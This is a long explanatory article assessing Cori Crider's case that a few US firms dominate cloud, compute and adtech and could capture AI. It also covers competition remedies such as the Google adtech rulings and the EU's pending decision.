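# Cori Crider on tech monopolies and the concentration of power in AI

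## Cori Crider's move from court cases to competition policy

Cori Crider is an American lawyer and campaigner who runs the Future of Technology Institute (FOTI), a think tank in Brussels. Since 2024 she has argued that a few US companies own too much of the infrastructure the digital economy runs on, and that their control is extending to artificial intelligence. She wants European governments to break these companies up, enforce existing competition laws, and make room for alternatives. Her argument belongs to a wider anti-monopoly movement, which holds that very large companies threaten to weaken democracy as well as raise prices. Her background is in litigation, not economics or AI research, and she has made her case mostly in short opinion articles and interviews.

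### From Guantánamo to Facebook's moderators

After Harvard Law School, Crider spent twelve years at the human rights organisation Reprieve, where she led a team representing Guantánamo detainees and survivors of US drone strikes, according to the Open Markets Institute's *Cori Crider* profile. In 2019 she founded Foxglove, a British legal non-profit, with Martha Dark and Rosa Curling. Foxglove says its wins during her five years there include the end of a Home Office algorithm for sorting visa applications and the withdrawal of the algorithm that graded A levels, the English school-leaving exams. It also brought cases for Facebook and Amazon workers and fought government plans for patients' health data. In September 2024 she left to become a senior fellow at both FOTI and the Open Markets Institute, an American anti-monopoly organisation. By April 2026 she was FOTI's executive director.

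Crider gave her fullest explanation of the move in a 2025 interview on the podcast Computer Says Maybe. It's a friendly interview, and the host, Alix Dunn, is an old collaborator who sits on Foxglove's board.

By Crider's account, the abuses she worked on in 2006 were physical, and her job was to get individual prisoners out of their cells. Under President Obama, more of her clients were people who had lost relatives to drones. She learned that some of those deaths came from "signature strikes", in which the US killed someone whose name it did not know because the movements and contacts of a mobile phone fitted a pattern. She calls this the first automated decision system she encountered. She then began to notice the same logic in credit scores and in the risk scores that prisons used. Edward Snowden's leaks about mass surveillance added a second worry. She thought that while campaigners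 had been watching the intelligence agencies, "a handful of California companies" had gathered a comparable store of information about everyone. Foxglove grew out of these concerns.

Crider says that winning a lawsuit turned her from litigation to market structure. Facebook ran its content moderation for eastern and southern Africa through an outsourcing firm in Nairobi. Daniel Motaung, a South African moderator there, tried to organise his colleagues and lost his job. Foxglove and its Kenyan co-counsel argued that Facebook was the moderators' real employer because it set their pay, pace of work and psychiatric care. The Nairobi employment court agreed, and Crider believes it was the first court anywhere to do so. Facebook appealed, and Crider expected some of the work to move to West Africa. Meanwhile, the industry courted Kenya's president with talk of jobs, and a bill appeared that would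 have undone the court wins.

A court victory bound one company on one point in one country, and the company could appeal, move or try to get the law changed. Crider said monopoly becomes "a power bigger than your democracy itself", and she concluded that nobody could hold such companies to account for long without first making them smaller.

The Kenyan story supports the first half of this better than the second. It shows how fragile a court win can be. But Crider mentions that Kenya had youth unemployment of around 40 per cent, and a government in that position will listen to almost any foreign company that promises work. A Facebook without Instagram and WhatsApp might have had noticeably less influence in Nairobi, but the episode isn't enough to tell.

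Nor can Kenya be the whole explanation, because the Nairobi rulings date from 2023 and Crider had already made a public case for competition law the year before. Crider, in *It's the Monopoly, stupid*, a 2022 post on Foxglove's website, started from the death of Molly Russell, a British teenager. A coroner had just found that posts about self-harm and suicide, specifically on Instagram, contributed to it. Her reasoning went roughly like this:

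- Social networks live on advertising, advertising needs attention, and viral posts hold attention.
- A company that damped down virality, or spent a lot more on moderators, would therefore earn less.
- In a competitive market, users who disliked the result could leave for something more decent. Facebook had bought Instagram and WhatsApp, so leaving one of its services often meant joining another.
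- Competition authorities mostly looked away, since users paid with data instead of cash and no price had gone up.

The decisive step in her argument was to ask whether Facebook's choices would have had such destructive consequences if people had had somewhere else to go. There is a decent reason to doubt that more choice would have helped, since rivals can compete on virality as easily as on decency. TikTok was already a serious rival by 2022, and it competed with a feed more compulsive than Facebook's. Instagram responded by copying the format. Crider acknowledged in the same post that competition law would not solve every social problem, and her later writing focuses less on the quality of services and more on political power.

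The change also reversed her attitude to the state. After treating government as the main danger for her first dozen working years, she was now asking governments to use powers that no campaign group has. She had little patience with the voluntary human rights principles that companies sign up to, and told colleagues at Amnesty International, "I like laws with cops". Dunn objected that states abuse technology too, and that she did not trust them with more of it. Crider answered that anti-monopoly policy is not a command economy, and that governments should change the rules and incentives of a market without choosing its winners. This answers a worry about central planning but does less to address Dunn's, because a government can misuse data held by a small local supplier as well as data held by Microsoft.

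### The institute and the texts

The Future of Technology Institute (FOTI) is a project of the Meliore Foundation. Its aims, according to a version of its *About Us* that a third party compiled with ChatGPT in April 2026, include designing market reforms, pressing for enforcement, supporting what it calls credible challengers to the dominant platforms, and building technical prototypes. Another aim is digital sovereignty, roughly a society's ability to control the digital systems it depends on, though people disagree about what this requires. The institute says it avoids corporate funding, which separates it from both the companies it criticises and any European cloud firms that would gain if its advice were followed, but it does not name its funders. FOTI has leads for France, Germany and the UK. The German lead, Tobias Bacherle, worked on digital sovereignty and AI as a member of the Bundestag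 from 2021 to 2025, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Tobias Bacherle* profile.

Four texts carry most of the argument since her move:

- **8 November 2024, Project Syndicate.** Crider (2024), in *The EU Must Break Up Big Tech*, addressed Teresa Ribera, then about to take charge of both competition and climate policy at the European Commission. The main subject is how those two jobs fit together. AI comes in as "a case in point", first for the energy and water that data centres use and then for the pull of the large cloud companies on European AI firms.
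- **Late 2024, Politico Europe.** Crider, in *Breaking up with Google*, urged the EU to follow US enforcers and break up Google's advertising business. The subject is adtech, the software that auctions advertising space on websites.
- **2025, Politico Europe.** "Digital sovereignty can't be bargained away", which she wrote with Robin Berjon, a technologist and FOTI senior fellow, is about Europe's dependence on US technology.
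- **April 2026, FOTI.** The institute's study of cloud services in European defence found that most of the countries it examined rely on US providers. Crider presented it to the press as executive director, for instance in Desmarais (2026), *Europe's defence cloud reliance risks US 'kill switch,' think tank warns*. It is the institute's work, and Bacherle also spoke for it as a researcher.

None of these is mainly about AI. Crider did present a documentary on it, *The World According to AI*, for Al Jazeera English in 2019, and in the podcast interview she pointed out that some of the outsourcing firms that moderate posts for Facebook also clean up the data companies use to train language models. Still, readers have to piece together her theory of AI monopoly from passages in articles about other subjects.

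### Break, enforce, build

Crider's article with Berjon sets out a programme in three steps: break, enforce, build. She explains the same ideas in an interview from that year. Breaking means taking apart the "choke points" in search, browsers, social media and cloud, where everyone else has to go through one company's product. Enforcing means applying Europe's existing law fully without waiting for American courts to act, which she regards as part of being sovereign. Building means helping alternatives find customers, for example by having a local authority give some preference to a local cloud provider.

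Crider insists that breaking up dominant companies and building alternatives have to happen together. She thinks public money for a European alternative will be wasted if a dominant company can buy the newcomer, tie it up in litigation or keep its own customers locked in. This is the most disputable part of her programme, since someone could support building alternatives and still think a good enough product would win customers without a break-up. Crider replies that investors won't fund the product in the first place. She cites a court brief in the Google search case, in which Y Combinator, the Californian start-up investor, told the judge that Google's dominance made it hard to fund challengers in search. Y Combinator stands to gain from a weaker Google, which is a reason to treat its claim with caution, but it also makes this kind of funding decision itself.

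### What the terms mean

**Cloud** means computing power, storage and software that customers rent over the internet from a provider's data centres. For example, a hospital is a cloud customer if it runs its appointment system on Amazon's machines instead of in its own server room. The largest providers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers.

*European AI Sovereignty Meets the Silicon Shortage* (2026), published by the International Center for Law & Economics, defines **compute** as "the processing power needed to train and run AI models". Most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. Asking a chatbot to summarise a letter uses a small amount for a few seconds, while training the chatbot took an enormous amount for weeks or months. Few companies own that much, so many AI developers rent it, often from hyperscalers.

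**Vertical integration** means that one firm owns several stages of a supply chain. For example, a supermarket chain might own farms and also stock other farmers' vegetables. This may well be cheaper for shoppers, but it becomes a competition problem when the other farmers have no other supermarket to sell to, because the chain can then favour its own vegetables. Google sells cloud services, develops AI models and puts those models into its search engine, so an AI start-up that rents Google's machines is buying from a competitor.

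**Divestiture**, or break-up, is a remedy that makes a firm sell part of its business. If a ferry company owned an island's only harbour and kept rival ferries out, a court could order it to sell the harbour. Courts rarely order divestiture, and the orders don't always last. A US court ordered the break-up of Microsoft, but a higher court overturned the order, and the company and the government settled in 2001, according to CEPA's *US Tech Antitrust Crusade Outdoes Europe*.

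In the interview, Crider argued that Google arguably would not have emerged without the Microsoft case, and that the computer age depended on action against AT&T, the American telephone monopoly. In 1956 the US government made AT&T license thousands of patents from its laboratory, Bell Labs, to other companies for free, including those on the transistor. Both examples support the claim that enforcement can open a market to newcomers. But neither remedy was a divestiture, since Microsoft stayed whole and AT&T kept its business while sharing its patents. They are therefore better precedents for forcing a monopolist to share something than for forcing it to sell. Crider herself compares the Bell patents with proposals to license out Google's search index.

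All of Crider's proposals also draw on the distinction between a **competition case** and the EU's **Digital Markets Act (DMA)**. In a competition case, the authority investigates one company's past conduct, proves that it broke the law, and only then asks for a remedy. This can take most of a decade, but the remedy can be drastic. The DMA instead sets standing obligations for the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. These apply whether or not a platform has caused harm, just as a restaurant must keep its fridge below a certain temperature even if nobody has fallen ill. The Centre for European Reform describes the DMA's purpose as forcing gatekeepers to act more fairly and allow more competition.

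Under the DMA, the Commission does not have to define a market and prove harm each time. But the DMA mostly governs behaviour, and the Commission can impose structural remedies only after systematic non-compliance. The kind of break-up Crider wants is therefore more likely to come from a competition case, which is a slow process.

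## How control of cloud, compute and data could let a few firms capture AI

Crider made her main argument about AI in a few paragraphs of the 2024 Project Syndicate essay. She didn't number her steps, but they come to this:

1. Google, Microsoft and Amazon control about two thirds of the world's cloud infrastructure.
2. AI developers need compute and data, and these companies hold a great deal of both.
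3. The companies therefore pull challengers into their orbit. Her example is Mistral, the French AI company, which partnered with Microsoft even though Microsoft was also OpenAI's largest investor.
4. So subsidies alone won't give Europe independent AI firms. Industrial policy is vital, she wrote, but European companies cannot hope to challenge Google or Amazon "in their current form".

The argument depends heavily on how strictly "need" is meant in the second step. A start-up that rents from Amazon for convenience is much less dependent on the company than one that would have to close without it.

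### Two thirds of the cloud

Crider's figure is about right. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) put the three companies at 63 per cent of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025. Amazon had 29 per cent, Microsoft 20 and Google 13, which add up to 62 because of rounding.

She also wrote that their share was "growing rapidly", but it had risen by only about a point a year since 2023, and a year later it had slipped back. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, gives their shares as 26, 19 and 16 per cent, or 61 per cent together. The market itself did grow rapidly, and the three companies' combined cloud revenue rose from about $71 billion a quarter to $110 billion in a year.

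Competition authorities usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market of many small firms scores close to zero. For the 2025 shares:

- The big three contribute 29² + 20² + 13² = 841 + 400 + 169 = 1,410.
- The other providers share the remaining 38 per cent. If none of them has more than 4 per cent, they add the most when nine have 4 per cent and one has 2, which comes to 148.
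- The index is therefore at most about 1,560.

The 2026 shares give at most about 1,450. The US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1* calls a market highly concentrated above 1,800, and presumes that a merger in such a market is harmful if it adds more than 100 points. The FTC, the other US competition authority, confirmed in February 2025 that these guidelines still apply. The worldwide cloud market is therefore below the threshold for high concentration, although US guidelines before 2010 would have called it moderately concentrated.

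The index isn't a good test of what worries Crider, because it only counts rivals that sell the same thing. It misses what happens when one company owns something that another can't do without. Suppose Amazon, with 26 per cent of the cloud market, bought Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and by 2026 had 2 per cent of that market itself. The index would rise by 2 × 26 × 2 = 104 points and stay well under 1,800. The guidelines have a second presumption, for mergers that create a firm with more than 30 per cent, but Amazon would have 28. On these figures neither presumption would apply to what would be one of the most consequential mergers in AI.

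Worldwide revenue isn't a market in the legal sense either, because a legal market contains the products and places a customer could realistically switch between. Using the worldwide total means treating Alibaba as a rival to Amazon, though a French hospital is unlikely to move its patient records to Alibaba. It also means grouping companies that want thousands of linked AI chips with companies that want payroll storage.

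A narrower market can look much more concentrated. In the UK, Amazon and Microsoft each receive between 30 and 40 per cent of cloud spending, according to Data Centre Review's *AWS, Microsoft to face competition probe* (2025). Even at 30 per cent each, the two firms alone would bring the index to 1,800, and any third provider would take it above the threshold.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) defined a market for cloud services and examined how customers behave in it. Its *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025) concluded that competition "is not working well". Customers pay egress fees to move their data out, and different providers' services don't work together easily. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* adds another problem, the terms on which Microsoft licenses its business software for use on cloud services. ITPro's *‘Misses the mark’: Microsoft, AWS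 hit out at CMA cloud competition report* says the CMA also pointed to economies of scale and to investments that a new entrant could not recover if it failed. Microsoft and AWS rejected the findings.

Crider would do better to lead with this than with the two-thirds figure. Her case depends on vertical integration and on how hard it is to leave a hyperscaler.

### Who supplies the start-ups

The most direct evidence for the second and third premises is *The real winners of the AI Race*, a 2025 study by SOMO, a Dutch non-profit that campaigns against corporate power. SOMO researcher Margarida Silva traced where the 12 most valuable generative AI start-ups got their chips, infrastructure, data, data workers and capital. Eleven used Nvidia's chips. Ten relied on Amazon, Microsoft and Google for infrastructure, and nine offered their models through those companies' platforms, where business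 customers pick a model from a catalogue. Of the three that didn't, Inflection had lost most of its staff to Microsoft and Adept to Amazon, and each had sold that company its intellectual property.

I find the nine more telling than the ten, because a catalogue can decide who gets to compete.

When the European Parliament chose Claude for its historical archives, it could only choose among the models on Amazon's platform, because a contract tied the EU institutions to Amazon's cloud. It could not have chosen a European model that wasn't listed there, even if it was better.

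The study counts suppliers, though, and doesn't measure how hard it would be to leave them. Some start-ups found alternatives to these suppliers. Elon Musk's xAI built a huge data centre in Memphis, after Musk had used his ownership of X and Tesla to get chips. Hugging Face trained its Bloom model on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, but used Amazon for another model. SOMO thinks these alternatives work for small projects or for Musk, the world's richest man.

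Nvidia isn't one of Crider's three companies, though it supplies more of the 12 than anyone else. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, found that about 78 per cent of alternative AI cloud providers had strategic partnerships with Nvidia, and that some had taken its money. A developer who leaves Amazon for a smaller cloud may end up depending indirectly on Nvidia.

Mistral, Europe's best-known AI company, is an awkward example for Crider because it raised European capital and began to acquire its own compute without Microsoft being broken up. SOMO reports that Microsoft's 2024 investment did require Mistral to commit to using Microsoft's cloud. But Microsoft put in only about €15 million, and Mistral soon found other backers. In September 2025 ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print advanced chips, took a major stake at a valuation of about $14 billion, a deal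 that cep's *Competition in Generative AI* cites. Mistral had also announced that summer that it would build up its own computing capacity in France, using Nvidia chips.

There is also an argument that depending on the giants is good for start-ups. Le Picard (2025) argues that rivalry keeps the American giants from slowing down, even at the risk of building too much capacity, and forces them to offer better terms, so European companies can develop products more cheaply. Le Picard doesn't deny that American companies dominate the whole supply chain, and cheap access isn't the independence Crider wants. But it does mean that a start-up can do well without that independence, at least while the giants are still competing with each other.

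### Is AI a natural monopoly?

In their Minnesota Law Review essay *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) respond to the broader fear that very few people or firms will control AI. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. In symbols, C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂), where C is the cost of producing a given quantity and Q₁ + Q₂ = Q. The market for AI models looks like it could be one because training a model is expensive and using it to answer one more question is cheap.

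Goldstein and Salib reply that training isn't expensive compared with the size of the market. They put the upfront cost of a leading model at around $1 billion and the cost of running it for users at perhaps $5 billion, against more than $10 billion in revenue. They also think followers catch up cheaply. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months, so a model that cost $100 million would cost about $12.5 million two years later. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its V3 model for just over $5 million, and the model far outperformed GPT-4, which had cost OpenAI more than $100 million. Goldstein and Salib admit that the $5 million leaves out the research that came first. But DeepSeek released V3 with open weights, so anyone can download and run it, and other companies don't have to repeat that research.

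The data half of Crider's second premise is weaker. Developers now improve their models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct ones. Goldstein and Salib conclude that user data is close to irrelevant for this. Models still first learn from enormous amounts of text, so data still matters, but a huge store of personal data is less of an advantage than it seemed in 2024.

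Anthropic has since offered some support for the argument about cheap followers. In "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier" (December 2026), its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that recent gains in capability had come mainly from algorithmic progress. But he also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so he was not suggesting that AI developers can do without data centres.

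All this is a good answer to anyone who expects one company to own the only good model. But Crider worries mostly about the cloud and chips underneath the models, which Goldstein and Salib deliberately set aside. They leave out vertical integration, and they grant that the cloud and chip markets look substantially more concentrated than the market for models. They also accept that a company with market power elsewhere in the supply chain could capture the gains from AI, which is quite close to Crider's argument. If model developers compete their profits away and all rent compute from the same three companies, those three companies do very well. By the essay's figures, running a model costs about five times as much as training it, so developers would still spend heavily on compute even if training became cheaper.

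Crider's critics have one good point against her on integration. Google designs its own AI chips, which now challenge Nvidia's near-monopoly, and it might never have built them if it had been confined to one layer.

### How independent are OpenAI and Anthropic?

In 2017 Google had the money, the data centres and the key invention behind today's language models, yet OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it. Goldstein and Salib argue that this shows newcomers can enter the market. But the newcomers had help from the incumbents. Big tech companies supplied 67 per cent of the funding for generative AI start-ups in 2023, according to Gambacorta and Shreeti (2025).

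Some of that help came with restrictions. Microsoft's original agreement barred OpenAI from using any other cloud, and SOMO found that a later version still gave Microsoft the right of first refusal. Microsoft gave up that right in October 2025, in a deal that also committed OpenAI to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic, and Amazon's customers get early access to Anthropic's models, though Anthropic told SOMO that the investment and the early access were agreed separately.

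By 2026 neither OpenAI nor Anthropic depended on a single backer. Amazon and Nvidia joined OpenAI's $110 billion funding round in February, and Anthropic raised $30 billion the same month. Anthropic had entered the top ten cloud providers by the autumn. Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, told Haranas that many of the newcomers would struggle to make a profit and that he expected consolidation.

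So the two start-ups can now play the cloud companies off against each other, which makes "capture" too strong a word. But they still need the cloud companies as a group, and Amazon has now invested in both start-ups, so Crider's word "orbit" fits reasonably well.

The fourth premise is easy to accept as a claim about subsidies *alone*, because a subsidised start-up will spend much of the money on Nvidia chips and American cloud services. SOMO gives the example of French support for a data centre that G42, a company backed by Microsoft, is building. But it doesn't follow that breaking up the hyperscalers would solve the problem. An independent Amazon cloud business would still have its economies of scale, and Mistral might still rent from it. The benefit would be that the cloud business no longer had a model of its own to favour.

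### Energy, water and the 662 per cent figure

Crider connects monopoly to harms people can already see. She lives in Barcelona, where drought restrictions in 2024 reportedly limited households to 200 litres of water per person per day while American companies were building large data centres in Spain.

She doesn't say how much water those data centres use or whether it comes from the same supply, so the comparison illustrates her point more than it supports it.

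The electricity figures, which SOMO quotes from the International Energy Agency, are more reliable. A typical AI data centre uses as much electricity as 100,000 households, and the largest ones under construction will use 20 times that.

Her most striking number is that the companies' actual carbon dioxide emissions "could be 662% higher than reported", which she credits only to "one study". It matches an analysis that the Guardian published in September 2024, covering data centres that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Apple owned between 2020 and 2022. The gap comes from two ways of counting emissions from electricity:

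- **Location-based** accounting uses the average emissions of the grid that the data centre is connected to.
- **Market-based** accounting lets a company subtract clean electricity it has paid for elsewhere, for instance by buying certificates from a wind farm.

Suppose a data centre uses 100 gigawatt-hours a year on a grid that emits 300 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. Its location-based emissions are 30,000 tonnes. If the company buys certificates for 87 of those gigawatt-hours, it can report 3,900 tonnes, so the location-based figure is about 7.7 times the reported one. A 662 per cent increase means 7.62 times as much, so certificates on that scale are enough to produce a gap of that size.

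The criticism behind the figure is fair, since a certificate doesn't change what the local power station burns. But the figure covers the companies' own data centres, not their total emissions, and it leaves out Amazon. Nearly all of the period also falls before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the figure captures very little of the AI boom. Market-based accounting is also a recognised standard, not a secret. Crider's charge that companies hide their impact is better supported for individual AI products, where SOMO reports that disclosure has worsened since ChatGPT came out.

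Monopoly is also not obviously to blame. A textbook monopolist produces less than a competitive industry would, and ten companies racing each other might well build more data centres than three. Crider says that the giants' power holds back smaller, less carbon-intensive models, but she offers no evidence, and DeepSeek's cheap training run is evidence against this. The more plausible link is political, since a very large company can press a government to approve its data centre with little scrutiny. SOMO describes French plans to override local authorities and allow exceptions to environmental rules. Planning law and honest emissions reporting would address that problem more directly than breaking up the companies.

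### What should AI rules tackle first?

Max von Thun (2023) argued in *Monopoly Power Is the Elephant in the Room in the AI Debate* that AI regulation was neglecting the main problem, monopoly power. He works for the Open Markets Institute, where Crider later became a fellow. In his view, the EU's AI Act concentrates on guardrails such as risk assessments and human oversight, and pays little attention to companies' size and power. At worst, he thinks, such rules strengthen the incumbents by driving smaller companies out of business. He wants authorities to examine partnerships like Amazon's with Anthropic, and to consider separating ownership of cloud infrastructure from ownership of models.

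He also warned that AI giants could distract policymakers with "far-off, improbable risks such as planetary extinction". Crider's essay doesn't mention extinction.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who regards catastrophic risk as urgent, answered this kind of complaint in a 2024 essay, *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He argued that societies can work on present harms and catastrophic risks at the same time. That seems right about attention, but von Thun's argument also depends on the risks being improbable, which he asserts without defending. Even an improbable catastrophe can deserve a lot of effort if it would be bad enough.

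The two agendas do conflict over slowing AI development. A safety advocate might see an agreement among rival AI companies to limit development as a sensible precaution, while a competition lawyer might consider it a cartel. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that AI companies have been asking Washington for more safety regulation and also for antitrust exemptions that would let them agree on such limits. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted their sincerity. A government could avoid much of the problem by setting the limits itself, so that companies wouldn't need to negotiate them with each other.

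Low-cost competitors complicate both agendas. Goldstein and Salib believe others can match the best models within about six months. If they are right, a pact among the leaders gains only a little time, and breaking them up does little to keep dangerous capabilities out of circulation.

Most of the cloud reforms can go ahead whichever risk takes priority, because making it cheaper to move data from Amazon to Google doesn't make any model more dangerous. Public money for new frontier developers is harder to justify to someone with Bengio's priorities, because governments would have to supervise each additional developer.

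## Breaking up Google and enforcing Europe's digital competition rules

Most of Crider's writing on break-ups concerns Google's advertising business. Although this isn't an AI business, the legal cases over it are the best test so far of whether a court or regulator will order a break-up, which she also wants for cloud computing.

### One company on both sides of the auction

When a reader opens a news article, an auction for the advertising space takes place while the page loads. Three kinds of software take part:

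- **The publisher's ad server** chooses which advertisement fills the space. Google's is DoubleClick for Publishers (DFP), which came with its purchase of the adtech firm DoubleClick in 2008.
- **Advertisers' buying tools** place the bids. Google has two, Google Ads and DV360, which big advertisers use.
- **The exchange** collects bids, picks a winner and takes a fee. Google's exchange, AdX, charged about 20 per cent for more than a decade.

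If a shoe company pays €10 for a thousand views through AdX, Google's ad exchange, Google keeps about €2 and the newspaper gets about €8, before any other fees. Google works for both the newspaper, which wants a high price, and the shoe company, which wants a low one. It also gains when the sale goes through its own exchange instead of a rival's. The Commission put Google's share at 91 per cent of publisher ad servers and 60 to 70 per cent of exchanges, according to the trade publication PPC Land (2026).

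Google used this position to favour AdX. At first, DFP offered each space to AdX before any other exchange, a practice known as First Look. Publishers got round it with header bidding, code in the web page that requests bids from several exchanges first. Google responded with Last Look, which let AdX see the best rival bid before making its own. Suppose a rival exchange bid €4 and an advertiser on AdX was willing to pay €6. AdX could win with €4.01. Without seeing the rival bid, it might have bid €5, and the publisher would have received 99 cents more.

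In 2017 Google also cut the bids that DV360 sent to other exchanges by up to 90 per cent, under an internal programme called Project Poirot. PPC Land reports that a publisher suing Google says this cost the exchanges using header bidding 20 to 30 per cent of their revenue. In 2019 Google stopped publishers from setting a higher minimum price for AdX than for rival exchanges.

A company that owned only an exchange could not have used any of these tactics, because each also required control of the publisher's tool or the advertiser's tool.

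### Why Crider wants a sale instead of a fine

Crider and Berjon's *Digital sovereignty can’t be bargained away* compares fines to "a parking ticket for monopolizing a sector worth tens of billions", and the figures mostly support the comparison. The Commission's 2025 adtech fine was €2.95 billion, or about $3.5 billion. Google's adtech business took in $30 billion that year, according to TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*, so the fine was roughly six weeks' revenue. Revenue isn't profit, and the $30 billion is a worldwide figure, but the fine still looks small for abuse that the Commission found had lasted from 2014 to 2025.

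A fine deters a company only if the expected fine is larger than the gain. Suppose a company earns €1 billion a year for ten years by favouring its own exchange, then faces a 50 per cent chance of a €3 billion fine. The expected fine is €1.5 billion and the gain is €10 billion. The fine would have to exceed €20 billion for the company to earn more by obeying the law.

That argument could also support much larger fines. The case for divestiture also depends on a sale changing the company's incentives. An independent owner of DFP would have no exchange of its own to favour, so it would do best by getting newspapers the highest price from any exchange. Regulators would no longer have to keep checking the auction code for a new version of Last Look.

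Even after a sale, DFP's new owner would start with about 91 per cent of the market and could raise its fees.

### Did Google cost Europe 30 per cent of its media jobs?

Crider and Berjon write that, as Google's share of digital advertising rose after 2008, Europe lost over 30 per cent of its media jobs and local reporting withered. They call the effects of Google's monopoly "brutal", but they show only that these trends coincided. In the same years, there was a financial crisis, readers gave up print, classified advertisements for jobs, cars and flats moved to specialist websites, and Facebook took a lot of advertising money. Newspapers would have cut jobs even if Google had never bought DoubleClick. A proper test would compare publishers that relied heavily on AdX with similar ones that didn't, but the article doesn't make this comparison.

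The evidence that Google took money from publishers is much better. US courts found that AdX's fee was well above the competitive level. Ribera said that Google's conduct reduced revenue for publishers, including news outlets, according to Computing's *Google fined €2.95bn by EU over ad-tech antitrust abuses*. The publishers also had few alternatives. Oxford Analytica cites an estimate that Google's exchange accounted for over 80 per cent of major European publishers' revenue from automated advertising in 2020.

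As a rough estimate, if competition had halved the 20 per cent fee, a publisher would have kept €90 of every €100 instead of €80, or 12.5 per cent more. A newspaper that earned a quarter of its income this way would have had about 3 per cent more in total. Rigged auctions also cost publishers money, so the true loss was probably larger, but it is still hard to see how it could account for the disappearance of 30 per cent of all media jobs. Google very likely made the decline worse, but the evidence doesn't show that it caused most of it.

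### From a preliminary view to two refusals

The Commission opened its adtech investigation in 2021 and sent Google formal objections on 14 June 2023 (Kluwer Competition Law Blog, 2023). Its preliminary view was that "only the mandatory divestment by Google of part of its services" would solve the problem (quoted in Wolters Kluwer, *Impact of the EC decision on Google’s AdTech*). Crider wrote in 2024 that the Commission had "concluded" this, which was too strong because Google could still contest the objections.

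American courts then ruled against Google twice. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that it had an illegal monopoly in online search. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that it had illegally monopolised the markets for publisher ad servers and ad exchanges, and unlawfully tied its ad server, DFP, to its exchange, AdX. She rejected a third claim, about tools for advertisers, because the government had not shown that they formed a real market, according to *Can the EU Still Break Up Google?* (Kirkwood, 2026).

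Crider had good reason to be hopeful then, but the remedies disappointed her. In September 2025 Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He banned exclusive deals that made Google the default search engine and ordered it to share its search index and some user data with competitors.

In the search case, the Justice Department originally wanted Google to sell its AI investments, including a stake in Anthropic, but dropped the demand before the remedies hearing. The AI Now Institute's *Felled by the Deregulatory Headwinds* (2025) criticised that reversal. A forced sale of the Anthropic stake would have affected the ownership of AI more directly than anything else in either case.

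On 5 September 2025, three days after Mehta's ruling, the Commission announced its €2.95 billion fine. It also ordered Google to stop favouring its own services and to end its conflicts of interest, but it did not order a sale. Ribera said that a structural remedy appeared to be the only effective one, and gave Google 60 days to propose its own remedy. In November Google offered to let rival ad servers receive AdX's bids in real time, to drop its pricing rules and not to rebuild First Look or Last Look, but it did not offer to sell anything.

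Brinkema accepted remedies much like these on 2 September 2026. A sale, she wrote, was "neither realistic nor needed". Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies*, a critical account of the ruling, sets out her main reasons:

- Google's tools were so closely integrated that separating them would be too complex.
- Making them work with rivals' tools, and sharing data, would do the same job.
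- Courts don't apply divestiture to unlawful tying.
- The government had not secured a buyer.
- AI might soon disrupt the market for advertising on websites.

The point about a buyer seems unfair. Interested companies did testify, but they said they couldn't commit before examining the business, which is normal for a purchase of this size. The government also had evidence against the first point, because Google itself had studied turning DFP into a separate product. Still, the judge's concern with practicalities suggests Crider gave good advice in 2024, when she urged Ribera to put her best people, including financial analysts, on the team designing a break-up.

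Judge Brinkema's argument about AI is harder to dismiss. She thought "imminent industry disruptions caused by AI" could overtake a long effort to break up Google's business. But changes that large could also make detailed rules for today's ad auctions out of date, and her rules will last six years.

Brinkema's most important disagreement with Crider is about whether to trust Google. The government showed that Google had repeatedly given up one tactic and then invented another. Brinkema replied that a structural remedy isn't meant to provide "certainty" that a monopolist will have no incentive to break the law again, whereas Crider thinks its purpose is to remove that incentive.

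### What Google has to do now

Google must connect DFP and AdX to Prebid, the open-source software that many publishers use for header bidding. It must also scrap its pricing rules and give publishers more data, and Google Ads may not favour Google's other tools when bidding in these auctions. The Department of Justice (2026) called this "substantial relief", but has not ruled out appealing the refusal to order a sale.

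These changes deal directly with several of the old abuses, but the order leaves out DV360, the tool Google used in Project Poirot.

European publishers may also have to wait for Google to open its ad exchange. The US government and Google filed a draft judgment on 2 October containing their competing wordings, and the judge had not signed it by 6 October (Rijo, 2026, *DOJ seeks 6 months, Google 12, to open its ad exchange*). The government wants Google to open the exchange within six months. Google wants twelve months, and under its wording publishers outside the US could wait up to 24.

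### Can Brussels order a break-up alone?

As of mid-October 2026 the Commission had still not decided on a remedy, and the campaign group Check My Ads said no decision was imminent, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). In March, the Commission had given itself more time to study Google's offer. The Next Web's *Brussels said only a breakup would fix Google’s ad tech* reports that some of the people behind the original complaint have privately given up on a sale. Tim Cowen, a lawyer for one complainant, said a break-up "was never going to change the world" and now thinks the critical issue is non-discrimination.

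The law lets the Commission impose a sale only if no behavioural remedy would be equally effective, or if an equally effective one would burden the company more than a sale. Google can cite Brinkema's ruling to argue that conduct rules are enough. The Commission could answer by pointing to its earlier Google cases, on shopping search and Android. Scott Morton and van den Boom's *Are competition authorities equipped to combat entrenched digital monopolies?* (2025) found that the remedies in those cases had failed to restore competition, and warned against giving digital companies too much room to help design their own remedies. (Scott Morton is a paid expert for advertisers suing Google in the UK.) In the adtech case the Commission has again let Google make the first proposal.

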